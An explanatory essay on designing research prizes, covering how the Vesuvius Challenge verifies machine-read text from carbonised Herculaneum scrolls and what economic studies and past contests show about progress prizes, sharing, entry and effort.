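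Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, launched the contest in March 2023 with the technology entrepreneurs Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. They offered $700,000 to the first team to read four passages from inside a scroll.

### How a false letter could get in

Reading a closed scroll takes three steps, and each can go wrong. First, researchers scan the scroll in three dimensions using X-rays from a particle accelerator. Then people and software trace the crumpled sheet through the scan and flatten it, a step called segmentation. If the trace slips to a neighbouring layer of papyrus, the flattened image joins pieces of text that were never next to each other.

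The last step, ink detection, leaves the most room for new methods. The scribes mostly used carbon-based ink, which is hard to distinguish from carbonised papyrus in an X-ray. A machine-learning model has to learn the faint differences from examples of known ink. Researchers had such examples from fragments that broke off when people tried to open scrolls by hand, because infrared photographs show the writing on the fragments. Hundreds of teams built models from these fragments in a Kaggle contest, but the models did not at first seem to work inside the scrolls.

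Casey Handmer, a contestant, noticed a cracked texture in the shape of a letter after hours of looking at flattened scans. Luke Farritor, a 21-year-old student, labelled similar strokes by hand and trained a model on them. He used the model to find more strokes, which he added to the training data. This is called pseudo-labelling because the labels are guesses, which a person refines with the help of a model.

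Training a model on hand-drawn labels can also make a mistake look like evidence. Suppose someone mistakes a crack in the papyrus for one side of the letter pi and labels the whole letter as ink. A model trained on that label may then show a clear pi in the same place, although the letter came from the person's label.

In October 2023 Farritor won $40,000 for finding the word "porphyras", meaning purple. A second contestant, Youssef Nader, found the same word by adapting the Kaggle models rather than looking for cracks by eye. The Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) called this an independent discovery, but also reported that Nader had seen Farritor's early results and chosen the same area. He then marked what looked like letter shapes and trained new models on them. His result supported Farritor's, but less strongly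 than if he had found the word without knowing where to look.

### The 2023 rule and four checks

The Vesuvius Challenge's *$700k/$100k/$50k Grand Prize (Dec 31)* required each of the four passages to contain at least 140 consecutive characters, with no more than 15% missing or illegible. Each passage therefore needed at least 119 legible letters, or 476 in all. A letter counted only if a reader could identify it by itself. In "th_ c_t s_t on the mat", for example, the missing vowels would have counted as missing even though anyone can fill them in. Without this rule, an expert in Greek could have made a partly invented text read fluently.

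The organisers used four main checks, which protect against different errors.

A technical team reran the winners' code and got similar images. This check would expose a doctored picture or software that did not work as described, but not necessarily a model that had memorised false letters, because the same model would produce the same letters again. The organisers knew that a cheat could hide an image inside a model this way, so their rules let them test a method on parts of the scrolls they had held back, where an entrant had no labels to memorise.

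They also compared entries. All the teams worked from the same flattened sheets, which the organisers' staff had traced, and different models produced very similar text. This agreement makes it unlikely that the letters came from a quirk of one model. But the teams could still share an error from the scan, the tracing or the labels that the organisers had paid contestants to publish. The winning team's automatic tracing software retraced well-known areas and recovered the same writing, which gave some protection against tracing errors.

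The third check limited how much of the papyrus a model could use at once. The rules strongly discouraged windows larger than 0.5 by 0.5 millimetres. The Vesuvius Challenge reported that letters in another scroll, PHerc. 1667, are 5 to 6 millimetres in size. A 0.5-millimetre window would cover about 1% of the square around one of those letters. The model estimates whether each patch contains ink, and letters appear only when software puts the patches together. The model can't complete a half-visible letter or predict the next word, because it never receives enough of the text at once.

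A small window doesn't prevent memorisation, though, because each patch has a distinctive texture. A model can learn that certain patches belong to a line the labeller drew, then reproduce that line piece by piece. The window limit therefore protects much better against false lines introduced by the model than against those drawn by the labeller.

Finally, papyrologists, who specialise in texts on papyrus, read the images without knowing who had submitted them. Understanding AI's *A volcano scorched hundreds of Roman scrolls* lists what they assess, including stroke shapes, letter forms, spacing and how the text fits its context. Their review catches ink-like patterns that aren't writing, and anonymity keeps them from favouring a team. The review would be weaker against a forger who knew Greek and had studied the handwriting.

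Reading the text is a strong check on accidental errors because random marks rarely spell anything. Eight letters drawn at random from the 24-letter Greek alphabet would spell "porphyras" about once in 110 billion tries. Even if a million eight-letter strings could pass as Greek, a random string would be one of them only about once in 110,000 tries. But the letters are not random if someone adjusted the labels until they looked right, so the value of the papyrologists' approval as evidence depends on the technical checks.

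The winning entry contained 15 columns of coherent philosophy about pleasure, with more than 2,000 characters. A shared mistake could easily have survived all four checks in a single doubtful letter, but it is very unlikely to have produced that much coherent text.

### A sharper scan

Better evidence came in 2026, when researchers rescanned the 2023 scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4. Each pixel of the new scan covered 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre, compared with 7.9 in the old one. Ink that had been almost invisible showed up as bright deposits on the papyrus. The Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) reported that these deposits matched the 2023 text "one-to-one".

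The match isn't completely independent, because Angelotti's team includes several people who ran the 2023 contest or won money in it, and the team used a model to separate the ink from the papyrus. But the deposits are visible in the scan before any ink model has processed it, so the match is much stronger evidence that the original judges were right to pay than another model's agreement would be.

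A funder can plan for this kind of confirmation. If a better measurement is likely to become possible within a few years, the funder can pay on the best evidence available and later use that measurement to check how well the judges did.

### What the 2027 rules guard against

The current grand prize is $800,000 for the first team to unroll and read any one of 13 whole scrolls by 25 June 2027. The table compares its rules, taken from the Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes*, with the 2023 rules.

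| | 2023 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Text required | Four passages of 140 characters | A whole scroll |
| Legible share | 85% of each passage | 70% of the surviving characters in each counted column |
| Letters guessed from context | Don't count | Don't count |
| Training on the area being read | No explicit ban | Banned |
| Model's window | Over 0.5 mm strongly discouraged | Any size, with evidence that the text is real |
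| Test on data with known answers | Not required | Required |
| Human input | No overall limit | Eight hours |

The organisers seem most worried about models memorising their training labels. In 2024 their rules for one prize allowed entrants to train on annotations, provided the model did not memorise them. The new rules forbid any overlap between the regions used for training and those in the final image. Even honest entrants can run into this problem by accident. In September 2026 the organisers paid a contributor for fixing a data leak in ink-training software, the kind of bug that lets a model train on material meant for testing it.

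Entrants who use pseudo-labels must also publish the data and the model from every round. A reviewer who doubts a letter can look back to see when it first appeared and whether a person drew it. Entrants must fix and report their random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements in training. This makes an exact rerun possible. A team could still train 50 models and submit the one with the most attractive letters, but it must also publish its full training records, which makes this easier to spot.

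The organisers have loosened the rule on window size. A larger window may help a model pick out faint ink, but it also makes it easier to produce false letters that look plausible. The organisers now require evidence instead of restricting the method, which fits the usual advice to state the goal and leave the method open. Entrants can provide this evidence by withholding some labelled data, training on the rest, and showing what the model finds in the withheld part.

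Such a test is useful but isn't conclusive, because the known answers come from other papyri. The early Kaggle models were excellent on fragments but failed inside the scrolls. A model could likewise produce few false letters on a fragment but many more on a scroll with different ink or worse damage.

The eight-hour limit is more about speed. The Vesuvius Challenge organisers write in *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* that they need full automation to read the collection in a reasonable time. People spent about 25 hours on each of the 31 turns of PHerc. 1667, or about 775 hours in total, and the new limit is about 1% of that. It also gives people less opportunity to nudge the result towards letters they hope to find. But entrants may spend unlimited time labelling general training data, so preventing this bias still depends mostly on the ban on overlap.

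Another rule bars entrants from using sharper scans of the scroll they submit. This keeps the contest focused on scans that are practical for a large collection. It may also let the organisers check entries independently wherever they have a sharper scan of part of an eligible scroll.

The rules still don't specify how many columns must be legible for a team to win. Papyrologists score each column independently, and a column counts only if they find it legible. If a team unrolled a whole scroll perfectly but produced readable text in only half of it, the organisers would have to decide whether that was a win. They can also pay a team that comes very close if nobody meets the criteria, which helps them avoid an absurd result but gives entrants less certainty.

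For a separate series of First Letters Prizes, entrants need to find just ten letters within four square centimetres of a scroll nobody has read. False positives are a bigger danger with so little text, and the organisers write that "we'd rather be slow than wrong". They ask entrants to mark the rows of writing and, where possible, show them against the papyrus fibres, because real lines of text usually run parallel to the horizontal fibres and accidental marks would do so only by chance.

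Strict checks can also reject a true discovery. The organisers allow for this in a $50,000 prize for the title of PHerc. Paris. 4. If they reject an entry and later find that its method was right, the entrant can still win.

### From four passages to a whole scroll

Most of the organisers thought the chance of success was below 30% when they announced the 2023 criteria (Vesuvius Challenge, 2024). Nader, Farritor and Julian Schilliger, a robotics student in Zürich, won the $700,000 prize within the year, and three other teams received $50,000 each. Together, the teams had read about 5% of one scroll.

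The Vesuvius Challenge's *2024 Prizes* (2024) set the next target, offering $100,000 for reading 90% of each of four scrolls. If the scrolls were the same length, that was 72 times as much text for a seventh of the money. The Challenge's list of winners shows no grand prize for 2024. The organisers later offered $200,000 for reading one entire scroll, with easier requirements for ink, but the list shows no award for that either.

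The first complete reading came in June 2026, when the Challenge's own research team unrolled and read PHerc. 1667. Donors funded the work, and no prize was paid for it. The organisers had withdrawn the prizes for the scroll's first letters and title when the team first found letters in it. Most of the team had come to the project as contestants, so the prizes contributed indirectly by attracting the people who achieved the result.

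"Complete" here refers to what is left of the scroll. Earlier attempts to open it had destroyed the outer layers, leaving a core 8 centimetres high, compared with at least 19 for a full roll. The team recovered the lower parts of 22 columns of a work on ethics, probably by a Stoic. Nine papyrologists transcribed the text but could not securely read about 4% of the writing surface.

The team accepted a reading only if the trace followed the papyrus closely, the letters stayed the same when the software ran again, and other experts agreed. Repeated runs are good at exposing random noise but poor at exposing a bias the model has learned. The team also tested its models on a column kept out of training. More text appeared after each round of pseudo-labelling, but the column had no correct labels, so the test could not show how many of the new letters were right. The best evidence for the reading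 is again that it makes sense as Greek.

In October 2026 the organisers awarded First Letters Prizes of $50,000 each for two other scrolls, PHerc. 343 and PHerc. 306B. In November they paid the same for each of three more. Jeff and David Chen found "of this man" in PHerc. 846A, Brian Koenders found a word that presumably means "all things together" in PHerc. 846B, and Priyank Aranke found a phrase in PHerc. 211 that may mean "and to the difference".

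Agreement between teams is now a weaker check than it was in 2023. According to the list of winners, most First Letters entries use the same ink model, written by one contributor. If that model tends to show some kind of damage as strokes, rival teams using it will find the same false strokes. The organisers could ask for a second image from an unrelated model, which would cost entrants little compared with a $50,000 prize.

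### The cost in expert time

Checking the 2023 entries took a month. The rules named six papyrologists and six technical reviewers, and the organisers described the papyrologists as working "day and night". Nobody seems to have published their hours, so what follows is a rough estimate. If six papyrologists each read 15 columns in each of the four leading entries, they made 360 readings. At one to two hours per reading, that is 360 to 720 hours. If reproducing each entry took another 40 hours, the total was 520 to 880 hours. At $100 an hour, the checking would have cost $52,000 to $88,000, or about 6% to 10% of the $850,000 in prizes.

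This is far more work than multiplying two primes or scoring a list of film ratings, but much less than making the discovery. The Vesuvius Challenge reports in *Awarding the amazing autosegmentation work from 2024* that staff had spent hundreds of hours tracing the winning region alone, not counting the contestants' work.

Checking will take longer as entries recover more text. The organisers' team recently unwrapped about 140 columns of PHerc. Paris. 4. If a 2027 entry is that long and two papyrologists score each column, they will need 280 to 560 hours at the same rate. Angelotti and colleagues estimate that the 179 best-preserved unopened scrolls contain 21,000 to 36,000 columns. Checking them all would take 12 to 42 years of full-time work, even with only one reader per column. Software may eventually unroll a scroll in an afternoon, but the organisers will still need papyrologists to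 interpret the text.

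## Partial credit and the sharing of intermediate results

Reading a scroll requires scanning it, tracing the papyrus and finding the ink, and few people are good at all three. A contest with a single large prize gives competitors a reason to keep their work to themselves, which the Vesuvius Challenge calls "hoarding" information, because rivals can use any published intermediate result to finish first.

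Suppose a problem has three steps, and three teams each specialise in a different one. Each team has an 80% chance of solving its own step and a 10% chance of solving each of the others. If nobody shares, a team can win only by solving all three steps itself. Its chance of doing so is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.8%, and the chance that at least one team succeeds is about 2.4%. If the teams publish every step they solve, the contest succeeds as long as somebody solves each one. The chance of that is about 84% for any one step and 59% for all three, so sharing makes success about 25 times as likely.

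But a team would be unwise to publish alone. Once it has solved its own step, it has a 1% chance of solving the other two. If it publishes, each rival's chance of finishing rises from 0.8% to 8%, and it gets nothing in return unless the rivals publish too. The teams could merge and split the prize, as the leading Netflix teams did, but they would have to find one another, and a team can't easily prove it has a valuable result without showing it.

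### The price of sharing

Secrecy also makes teams repeat one another's work. In *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016) model a project as a set of steps that each take a random amount of time. A project might have ten consecutive steps and ten equally good teams, each needing a month per step on average. If the teams publish each result immediately, they finish in about one month, because the first team to solve each step takes about three days on average. If they hide everything, the fastest team needs nearly six months, and the other nine spend those months on the same steps.

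A funder can change this by paying for each step. Banerjee and colleagues analyze a race between two equal teams in which the second step takes twice as long as the first. Suppose the second step pays $1 million, and one team has just solved the first. If it publishes its result, it collects the prize for the first step and has an even chance of winning the $1 million. If it keeps the result secret and starts on the second step, it has a one-in-three chance of finishing before its rival solves the first step and collecting both prizes. Otherwise, the rival claims the prize for the first step, and the two teams race for the $1 million on equal terms.

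With a first prize of $100,000, publishing is worth $600,000 on average and hiding is worth $700,000. With a first prize of $400,000, publishing is worth $900,000 and hiding $800,000. The two are worth the same when the first prize is $250,000.

Banerjee and colleagues show that if the funder pays for each step in proportion to its expected time, each team does best by sharing its results, provided the others do too. When the steps form a simple chain, the early prizes can be a fraction of that size. The fraction equals the strongest team's share of the field's total ability, which is a half with two equal teams and a tenth with ten. The funder must therefore offer larger early prizes when one team is much stronger than the rest. Alliances also require larger prizes, because their members can share results privately and exclude everyone else. With ten equal teams, the fraction rises from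 a tenth to nine-tenths if the funder wants to make every possible alliance unprofitable.

Partial credit works only if the funder can list the steps in advance and knows roughly how hard they are, but in research, entrants often discover the steps by completing them.

### What entrants should know about their rivals

Teams that hear of a rival's success learn that the problem can be solved, even if the rival keeps its method secret. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, ask when an organiser should release such news in a contest for a single breakthrough that may be impossible. The organiser can announce a success immediately or wait until the deadline, and can pay only the first successful team or split the prize among all successful teams.

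The central trade-off is between the reward for success and entrants' belief that success is possible. Paying the whole prize to one winner maximises the reward. But if the organiser announces every success immediately, entrants who hear no announcement can infer that everybody has failed so far, and they may decide that the problem is hopeless.

Suppose two teams compete for $100,000 over two rounds, and each round costs a team $9,000. The problem has a 50% chance of being solvable. If it is, each team has a 60% chance of solving it in each round it works. Both teams work in the first round. If they learn that both have failed, they should lower their estimate of the chance that the problem is solvable to about 14%. Another round is then worth at most $8,300 to a team, even if its rival has given up. That is less than the $9,000 cost, so both stop.

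Now suppose the organiser says nothing until the end and splits the prize between successful teams. A team that failed in the first round doesn't know how its rival did. There is a 17% chance that the rival succeeded. In that case the problem is solvable, and another round offers a 60% chance of half the prize, for an expected $30,000. There is an 83% chance that the rival failed too, and then another round is worth only about $5,800. On average, another round is worth about $9,900, more than it costs, so the team keeps working. The chance that somebody solves the problem rises from 42% to 49%.

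The organiser has to both hide successes and split the prize. If it hides successes but pays only the first team to succeed, the possibility that a rival has succeeded gives a team no reason to continue, because the prize would already be gone. Teams still stop if the organiser splits the prize but announces successes, because they learn that both have failed.

Halac and colleagues find that a secret contest with a shared prize works best if a team would keep going for an equal share even after all its rivals had succeeded. If a team would not work for half the prize, the usual public, winner-takes-all contest is better. Secrecy also has drawbacks that may matter to the funder, since teams can keep working after the problem is solved and nobody can use the solution before the deadline.

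*Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, models partial progress by dividing a contest into two stages. News that a rival has finished the first stage encourages other teams, because it shows that the stage is possible, but also discourages them, because they are now behind. With a live leaderboard, teams give up sooner when nobody is making progress, though they finish faster if somebody does. In the model, the organiser gets better results by announcing nothing until a set date, then revealing any progress and paying an intermediate prize for it. This approach also beats a single grand prize if the first stage looks unlikely to be possible and the second takes much longer.

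The entrants in these models care only about money and calculate perfectly, so the exact rules shouldn't be taken too seriously. But the warning about leaderboards is still useful. On a very hard problem, a public leaderboard that shows only zeros for months may drive away people who would otherwise keep trying.

### An experiment with open and closed contests

In *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested what happens when entrants can read one another's work. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest platform, to write a program to annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The problem came from Harvard Medical School, and a computer scored every submission.

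The researchers divided the members at random into three groups of similar skill and gave them two weeks. In the closed group, people could see one another's scores but not their code. In the open group, everyone could read every submission as soon as it arrived. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

The closed and open groups each had $1,000 a week in prize money. In the closed group, it all went to the five best entries. In the open group, half went to the five best entries and half to the people whose code the winners said they had used, so giving credit did not reduce the winners' share.

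| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Openness reduced effort but improved the best result. The 33 people who submitted in the open group reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the closed group. But 30 of them read other people's code, and they looked at about 34 submissions each. The open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's, so openness helped the strongest entries, which suits a funder who needs one good solution.

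Boudreau and Lakhani also conclude that openness narrowed the search. The open group tried fewer approaches, but it also made less than a third as many submissions, which could explain much of the difference. Its submissions were also more concentrated on a few approaches, all from the more promising half of those anyone tried, and this is better evidence of a narrower search. Such concentration saves effort if the best approach is among those few, but otherwise the group may never find it.

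The experiment had only one group for each rule, so a single brilliant entrant could account for much of the gap between 71 and 100. The mixed group's best score fell between the other two, which makes that somewhat less likely. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that open contests generally produce better solutions. A policy summary by the Innovation Growth Lab suggests sharing intermediate work when an effective approach is already known, and waiting until the end when none is known. The experiment supports the first half of that advice better than the second, because it didn't include a problem that nobody knew how to approach.

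### Three kinds of progress prize

The Netflix Prize, the Vesuvius Challenge and the ARC Prize all offered progress prizes, which pay for partial results toward a grand prize. All three required winners to publish something, but they differed in how often they paid and for what.

| Contest | Prize | What earned it | What winners published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, from 2006 | $50,000 a year | The lowest error, if at least 1% below the last winner's | A description of the method, but not the code |
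| Vesuvius Challenge, 2023 | Often $1,000 to $10,000, about every two months | Useful software, data or findings | The code or research |
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | $37,500 for the June milestone, with another in September | The best open-source entries at that date | The code |

Netflix set the first year's target at an error of 0.9430, 1% below Cinematch's. The leading team achieved an improvement of 8.43% on the public leaderboard. The next target was 1% below the last winner's error, or an improvement of roughly 9.3% over Cinematch. Another 1% would have passed the 10% required for the grand prize, so there was room for only one more progress prize. Netflix also paid only the best team each year. A team with a good idea and a mediocre score had no financial reason to publish, and the leader could keep an improvement secret for months.

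The Vesuvius Challenge paid more people and paid them more often. Casey Handmer won a prize for noticing the cracked texture of the ink and told the other contestants about it. Luke Farritor then used that texture to find the first word. The organisers say that winners also used their prize money to buy equipment and computing, or to work fewer hours at their jobs and spend more time on the scrolls.

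The small prizes also helped the 2023 winners find one another. By the time they teamed up, Farritor and Youssef Nader had won prizes for finding letters, and Julian Schilliger had won three for improving the software used to trace the papyrus, so anyone following the contest could see what each was good at. Together they had two strong ink detectors and the best automatic tracing.

The amounts look too small to persuade someone who cared only about money to share a decisive breakthrough. A prize of $10,000 was 1.4% of the $700,000 grand prize. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, with ten equal teams, that is enough to make a team share a step only if it takes at most about a seventh as long as the final one. But the contestants also enjoyed the project and the recognition. Most had little chance of winning the grand prize, so they gave up less by publishing than a favourite would have.

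The ARC Prize paid at fixed dates for the best open entries. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won in June with a program that let a small language model write and run code to work out each game. The second- and third-place teams both built on a template the organisers had published. The organisers encouraged other entrants to copy any of the three winning entries and improve on it before the September milestone. A team can still keep its later ideas to itself, since it reveals only what it chooses to submit by the milestone date. The ARC Prize also awards separate prizes for papers, which can reward a promising idea before it produces a high score.

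### When nobody can measure progress

Partial credit requires a way to measure progress before anyone solves the whole problem. The Netflix Prize measured prediction error, which fell by small amounts, and the ARC Prize measured the percentage of puzzles solved. In early 2023 the Vesuvius Challenge had no comparable measure for the scrolls themselves, because nobody had found a letter inside one. It could run a $100,000 Kaggle contest for ink detection only because the broken fragments came with photographs that showed where the ink was.

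The Vesuvius Challenge considered offering prizes for segmentation, the tracing and flattening of the papyrus, but decided against it. A good trace would reveal ink, but without a working ink detector the organisers could not test whether a trace did so. They could have measured the area traced, but paying for quantity would have rewarded fast, careless work. Segmentation was also tedious and took a long time to learn, so they thought people should have guaranteed pay. The organisers also wanted to adjust the work as they went, and prizes gave feedback too slowly for that.

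The organisers hired a full-time team to do the tracing instead, and released the flattened sheets to everyone. The decision was somewhat controversial at the time. They wrote that they were willing to "run out onto the field and kick the ball a little". The labour cost more than $100 per square centimetre, but Handmer soon found the cracked texture by studying the team's flattened sheets.

The paid work and the prizes also supported each other. The organisers offered prizes for software that would help the paid team trace larger and harder areas. As expert users who worked with the tools daily, the team could recognise progress that no formula measured.

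Once ink detection worked, segmentation became much easier to judge, and the organisers began offering larger prizes for it. The Vesuvius Challenge paid $60,000 in December 2024 for software that reproduced the 2023 tracing faster, and $200,000 in March 2026 through a Kaggle contest on detecting the papyrus surface. Ben Kyles, one of the people it had hired to trace by hand, won a $20,000 progress prize in July 2026 for software that does part of the job automatically. A funder facing a similar bottleneck can pay wages until someone finds a way to measure the work, then switch to prizes.

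### Paying for steps that lead nowhere

A team can score higher on a measure of progress without getting closer to success. If the Ansari XPRIZE had paid progress prizes for altitude, balloonists could have won the early ones, even though no balloon can reach the 100-kilometre goal. Progress prizes also favour approaches that improve quickly at the start. A team that abandons the leading method for a better idea may score worse and earn nothing for a year.

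Sharing can make this worse by concentrating teams on the same step. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, when several steps are available at once, the prizes that encourage sharing also lead all the teams to work on the same one. This does no harm in the version where the best team is best at everything, because every step is solvable and necessary, but in real research the popular step may be a dead end.

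Dead ends are often hard to recognise at the time. The ink detectors from the $100,000 Kaggle contest at first seemed useless inside the scrolls, and a funder reviewing them that summer might have judged the money wasted. By October, Nader had adapted them to read a scroll.

Organisers can reduce the risk by paying for results after people have found them useful. The TopCoder experiment did this by letting the winners direct half the money to the people whose code they had used. The Vesuvius Challenge relies on its organisers' judgement. It paid $145,750 in progress prizes for July to October 2026, more than half of it in four awards of $20,000. It also paid $250 at a time for small repairs, such as making a tool work on Windows. The organisers use much of this software themselves, so they can see what helps. But contestants can't be sure beforehand what their work will earn.

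Some failed attempts are worth paying for. In August 2026 the Vesuvius Challenge gave $1,000 to two people who had tried to find letters in the scroll PHerc. 0826 and published their commands, failures and costs. The next team to attempt the scroll could then avoid the same mistakes. If the competition had rewarded only finding letters, that team would not have had this information.

Progress prizes weaken one of the main attractions of a prize for funders, which is paying only for success. The Google Lunar XPRIZE spent more than $6 million on milestones, and nobody reached the Moon. Whether such payments are worthwhile depends on how much the entrants need one another's results. If a solution to the three-step problem were worth $10 million to the funder, sharing would add about $5.6 million to the contest's expected value, enough to cover many wasted progress prizes. If each team instead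 had an 80% chance of solving each step, the contest would have an 88% chance of success without sharing and 98% with it. The gain would then be worth only about $900,000, and the funder would have much less reason to pay for intermediate results.

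## Who enters, how much effort a prize buys, and whether prizes work

Progress prizes and sharing rules help only if capable people enter. Someone who cares only about money will compare the cost of the work with the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. That chance depends on how much everyone else spends, so economists treat the decision as a game.

### What the money alone would buy

In the simplest version of the model, a team's chance of winning equals its share of everything the teams spend. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, works out the consequences. If a team spends *x* on a prize worth *V*, and its rivals spend *S* between them, its expected profit is

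*Vx* / (*x* + *S*) − *x*.

The team should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. If *n* equally good teams competing for a prize of *V* all do this, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², for a total of *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Suppose ten teams compete for $700,000, the total that ARC Prize offered in 2026 for ARC-AGI-2. Each team spends $63,000, and together they spend $630,000. A one-in-ten chance of the prize is worth $70,000, so each team expects to make $7,000. No team can gain by changing its own budget. Its expected profit would fall to about $4,900 if it raised its spending to $100,000, and to about $5,200 if it cut its spending to $30,000.

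| Teams | Each spends | All spend | Expected profit per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $175,000 | $350,000 | $175,000 |
| 10 | $63,000 | $630,000 | $7,000 |
| 100 | $6,930 | $693,000 | $70 |
| 1,455 | $481 | $699,519 | 33 cents |

In Corchón's model, doubling the prize doubles what each team spends. Adding teams makes each one spend less, and their total spending never reaches the value of the prize. The total is lower when the result depends more on luck. In one version of the model, a team that doubles its spending improves its odds against each rival by only about 41%, and ten teams spend half as much as they would if doubling a team's spending doubled its odds.

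If anyone can enter, teams keep joining until the expected profit falls to what they could earn elsewhere. With a $700,000 prize, the field stops at ten teams if each could earn $7,000 doing something else. But ARC Prize reported that 1,455 teams entered its 2025 competition, which would put each team's expected profit at 33 cents. Most of them must have wanted something besides money, or greatly overestimated their chances.

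### What the model leaves out

Karim Lakhani, who studies contests at Harvard Business School, told Xconomy (2009) that entrants usually spend far more money than they could hope to win. He thought they did it for status, for the chance to test themselves and learn from rivals, and for fun. The Ansari XPRIZE teams together spent at least five times the $10 million purse, which fits the model only if winning was worth far more to them than the prize money.

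The programming platform TopCoder pays cash in only about a third of its regular algorithm contests, and its executives told researchers that cash made little difference to performance. Members care about their public ratings, which some employers look at when hiring. A funder can therefore get more work for the same money by making a win visible and respected, which is easier when the problem is famous.

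Other omissions work against the funder. The $7,000 average profit in the example combines a 90% chance of losing $63,000 with a 10% chance of gaining $637,000. A large company could take that bet many times, but a researcher with $100,000 in savings would be unwise to take it once. Many people couldn't take it at all, because they don't have $63,000 and no bank would lend it against a one-in-ten chance. Seed money or progress prizes can solve this problem, but a larger purse doesn't.

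The model also assumes that the teams are equally good. Corchón shows that when they differ, the weaker ones may do best to stay out. If two teams are equally efficient, a third whose work costs at least twice as much should spend nothing. A strong favourite who makes a contest look promising can therefore also deter other teams from entering.

### What happens when rivals are added

Some economic models put the ideal number of competitors at two, because each extra rival gives everyone less reason to try. But more entrants also mean more chances of getting a good solution, and a funder usually needs only one. Terwiesch and Xu (2008) model both effects together in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*.

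Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured the effects of adding rivals in 9,661 TopCoder contests on 645 problems. TopCoder divided the hundreds of people at each event into "rooms" of up to 20, who competed on the same three problems for 75 minutes while software scored their programs. Room sizes varied, mostly from 15 to 20, partly because some people who signed up did not appear. The researchers could therefore compare rooms that had the same problem but different numbers of rivals, after adjusting for skill.

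Each extra rival lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points, so going from 15 people to 20 would lower it by about 23 points, or 8%. The effect was similar in contests with no prize money. The best score in the room hardly changed, which suggests the extra chances of an outstanding solution roughly made up for the lost effort.

The type of problem also mattered. One easy problem was to work out how many playing cards it would take to build a bridge out over the edge of a table, and 82% of the submitted solutions were correct. A harder one, about passing and shooting in basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5.5 points on problems that drew on a single area of knowledge, but raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several.

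Boudreau and colleagues conclude that funders should open a contest to everyone only when it is very uncertain how to solve the problem. The study provides fairly good evidence that extra rivals do less harm on these problems than on others, but it leaves open whether they do any good. The estimated gain is 2.2 points, and a rough calculation from the published errors puts the margin at nearly four points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero.

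Strong entrants may also react differently from weak ones to a larger field. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrected mistakes in Terwiesch and Xu's theory and showed that some experts may work harder when there are more entrants, because they expect to face a better runner-up. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found this pattern at TopCoder, where most people did worse with more rivals but the most skilled did better.

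These numbers don't apply directly to a large scientific prize. TopCoder's designers knew that every problem had a solution, and nobody had to spend money or give up a job to look for it. Everyone in the rooms had also already decided to compete, so the study can't show whether a crowded field deters a good laboratory that would have to commit two years. The same mechanisms probably operate in large prizes, but the relative sizes of their effects may be very different.

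### When outsiders win

The people most likely to solve a problem may be ones a funder wouldn't think to ask. Jeppesen and Lakhani, in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that companies posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers rewards for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the companies judged their solutions without knowing who sent them. Solvers were more likely to win the further their own field was from the problem's.

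This is good evidence for opening problems to people from many fields, but it doesn't mean that outsiders are generally better at science. Most of the companies had first tried to solve the problems in their own laboratories, and they would have had no reason to post a problem that a standard method had solved. The posted problems were therefore mostly ones that the obvious experts had already failed to solve. The outsiders also chose which problems to attempt, and a physicist who sends in an answer to a chemistry problem has probably recognised something familiar in it.

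Solvers earned the reward for only about 30% of the problems. The problems were also fairly small tasks that a company had taken from a larger project and described precisely. An outsider can supply a missing idea for such a task in a few weeks. Outsiders have much less chance of reaching a goal that takes years of work with specialised equipment, unless the organiser first breaks it into pieces, as the Vesuvius Challenge did.

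### A century of farm machinery

The best historical evidence that prizes cause innovation comes from agriculture. From 1839 to 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England tested new inventions at its annual shows and awarded medals and money to the best. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, matched these awards with patent records. They found that prizes greatly increased the number of entries and improved the quality of patents at the time.

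A simple comparison could be misleading, because a society might offer prizes for technology that is already advancing quickly. But in some periods the Society rotated its prizes between types of invention on a strict schedule. If patents for one type improve when its turn comes, the prize is a more likely cause than a boom that happened to occur at the same time. The effect on patents was especially clear under this rotation, and the researchers could not explain it by inventors moving over from other work.

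Medals mattered more than money, and an earlier version of the paper found that the gold medal had an especially large effect on entries. A manufacturer could presumably use a gold medal to sell machines to farmers, so the medal's value may have come largely from sales. Someone who wins a medal for a theoretical result has no product to sell, though the medal may help them get a job or a grant. The Society also judged machines it could test, and it offered prizes every year. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for regular prizes for practical improvements than for a single large prize for a discovery that may be decades away.

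Zorina Khan, the sceptic at the National Academies workshop, reached a less favourable conclusion in *Prestige and Profit*, where she examined several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. Inventors with something valuable to sell usually took out a patent and ignored the prizes. The Society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to give up their most profitable option for a modest award. As a result, the prizes attracted inventions that were worth less in the marketplace.

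The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because prizes seem to work better when they add to an inventor's other rewards than when they replace them. Khan's result is also less worrying for basic research, because there is often nothing to patent. But the ARC Prize's rule on publishing code deters the leading AI companies for a similar reason.

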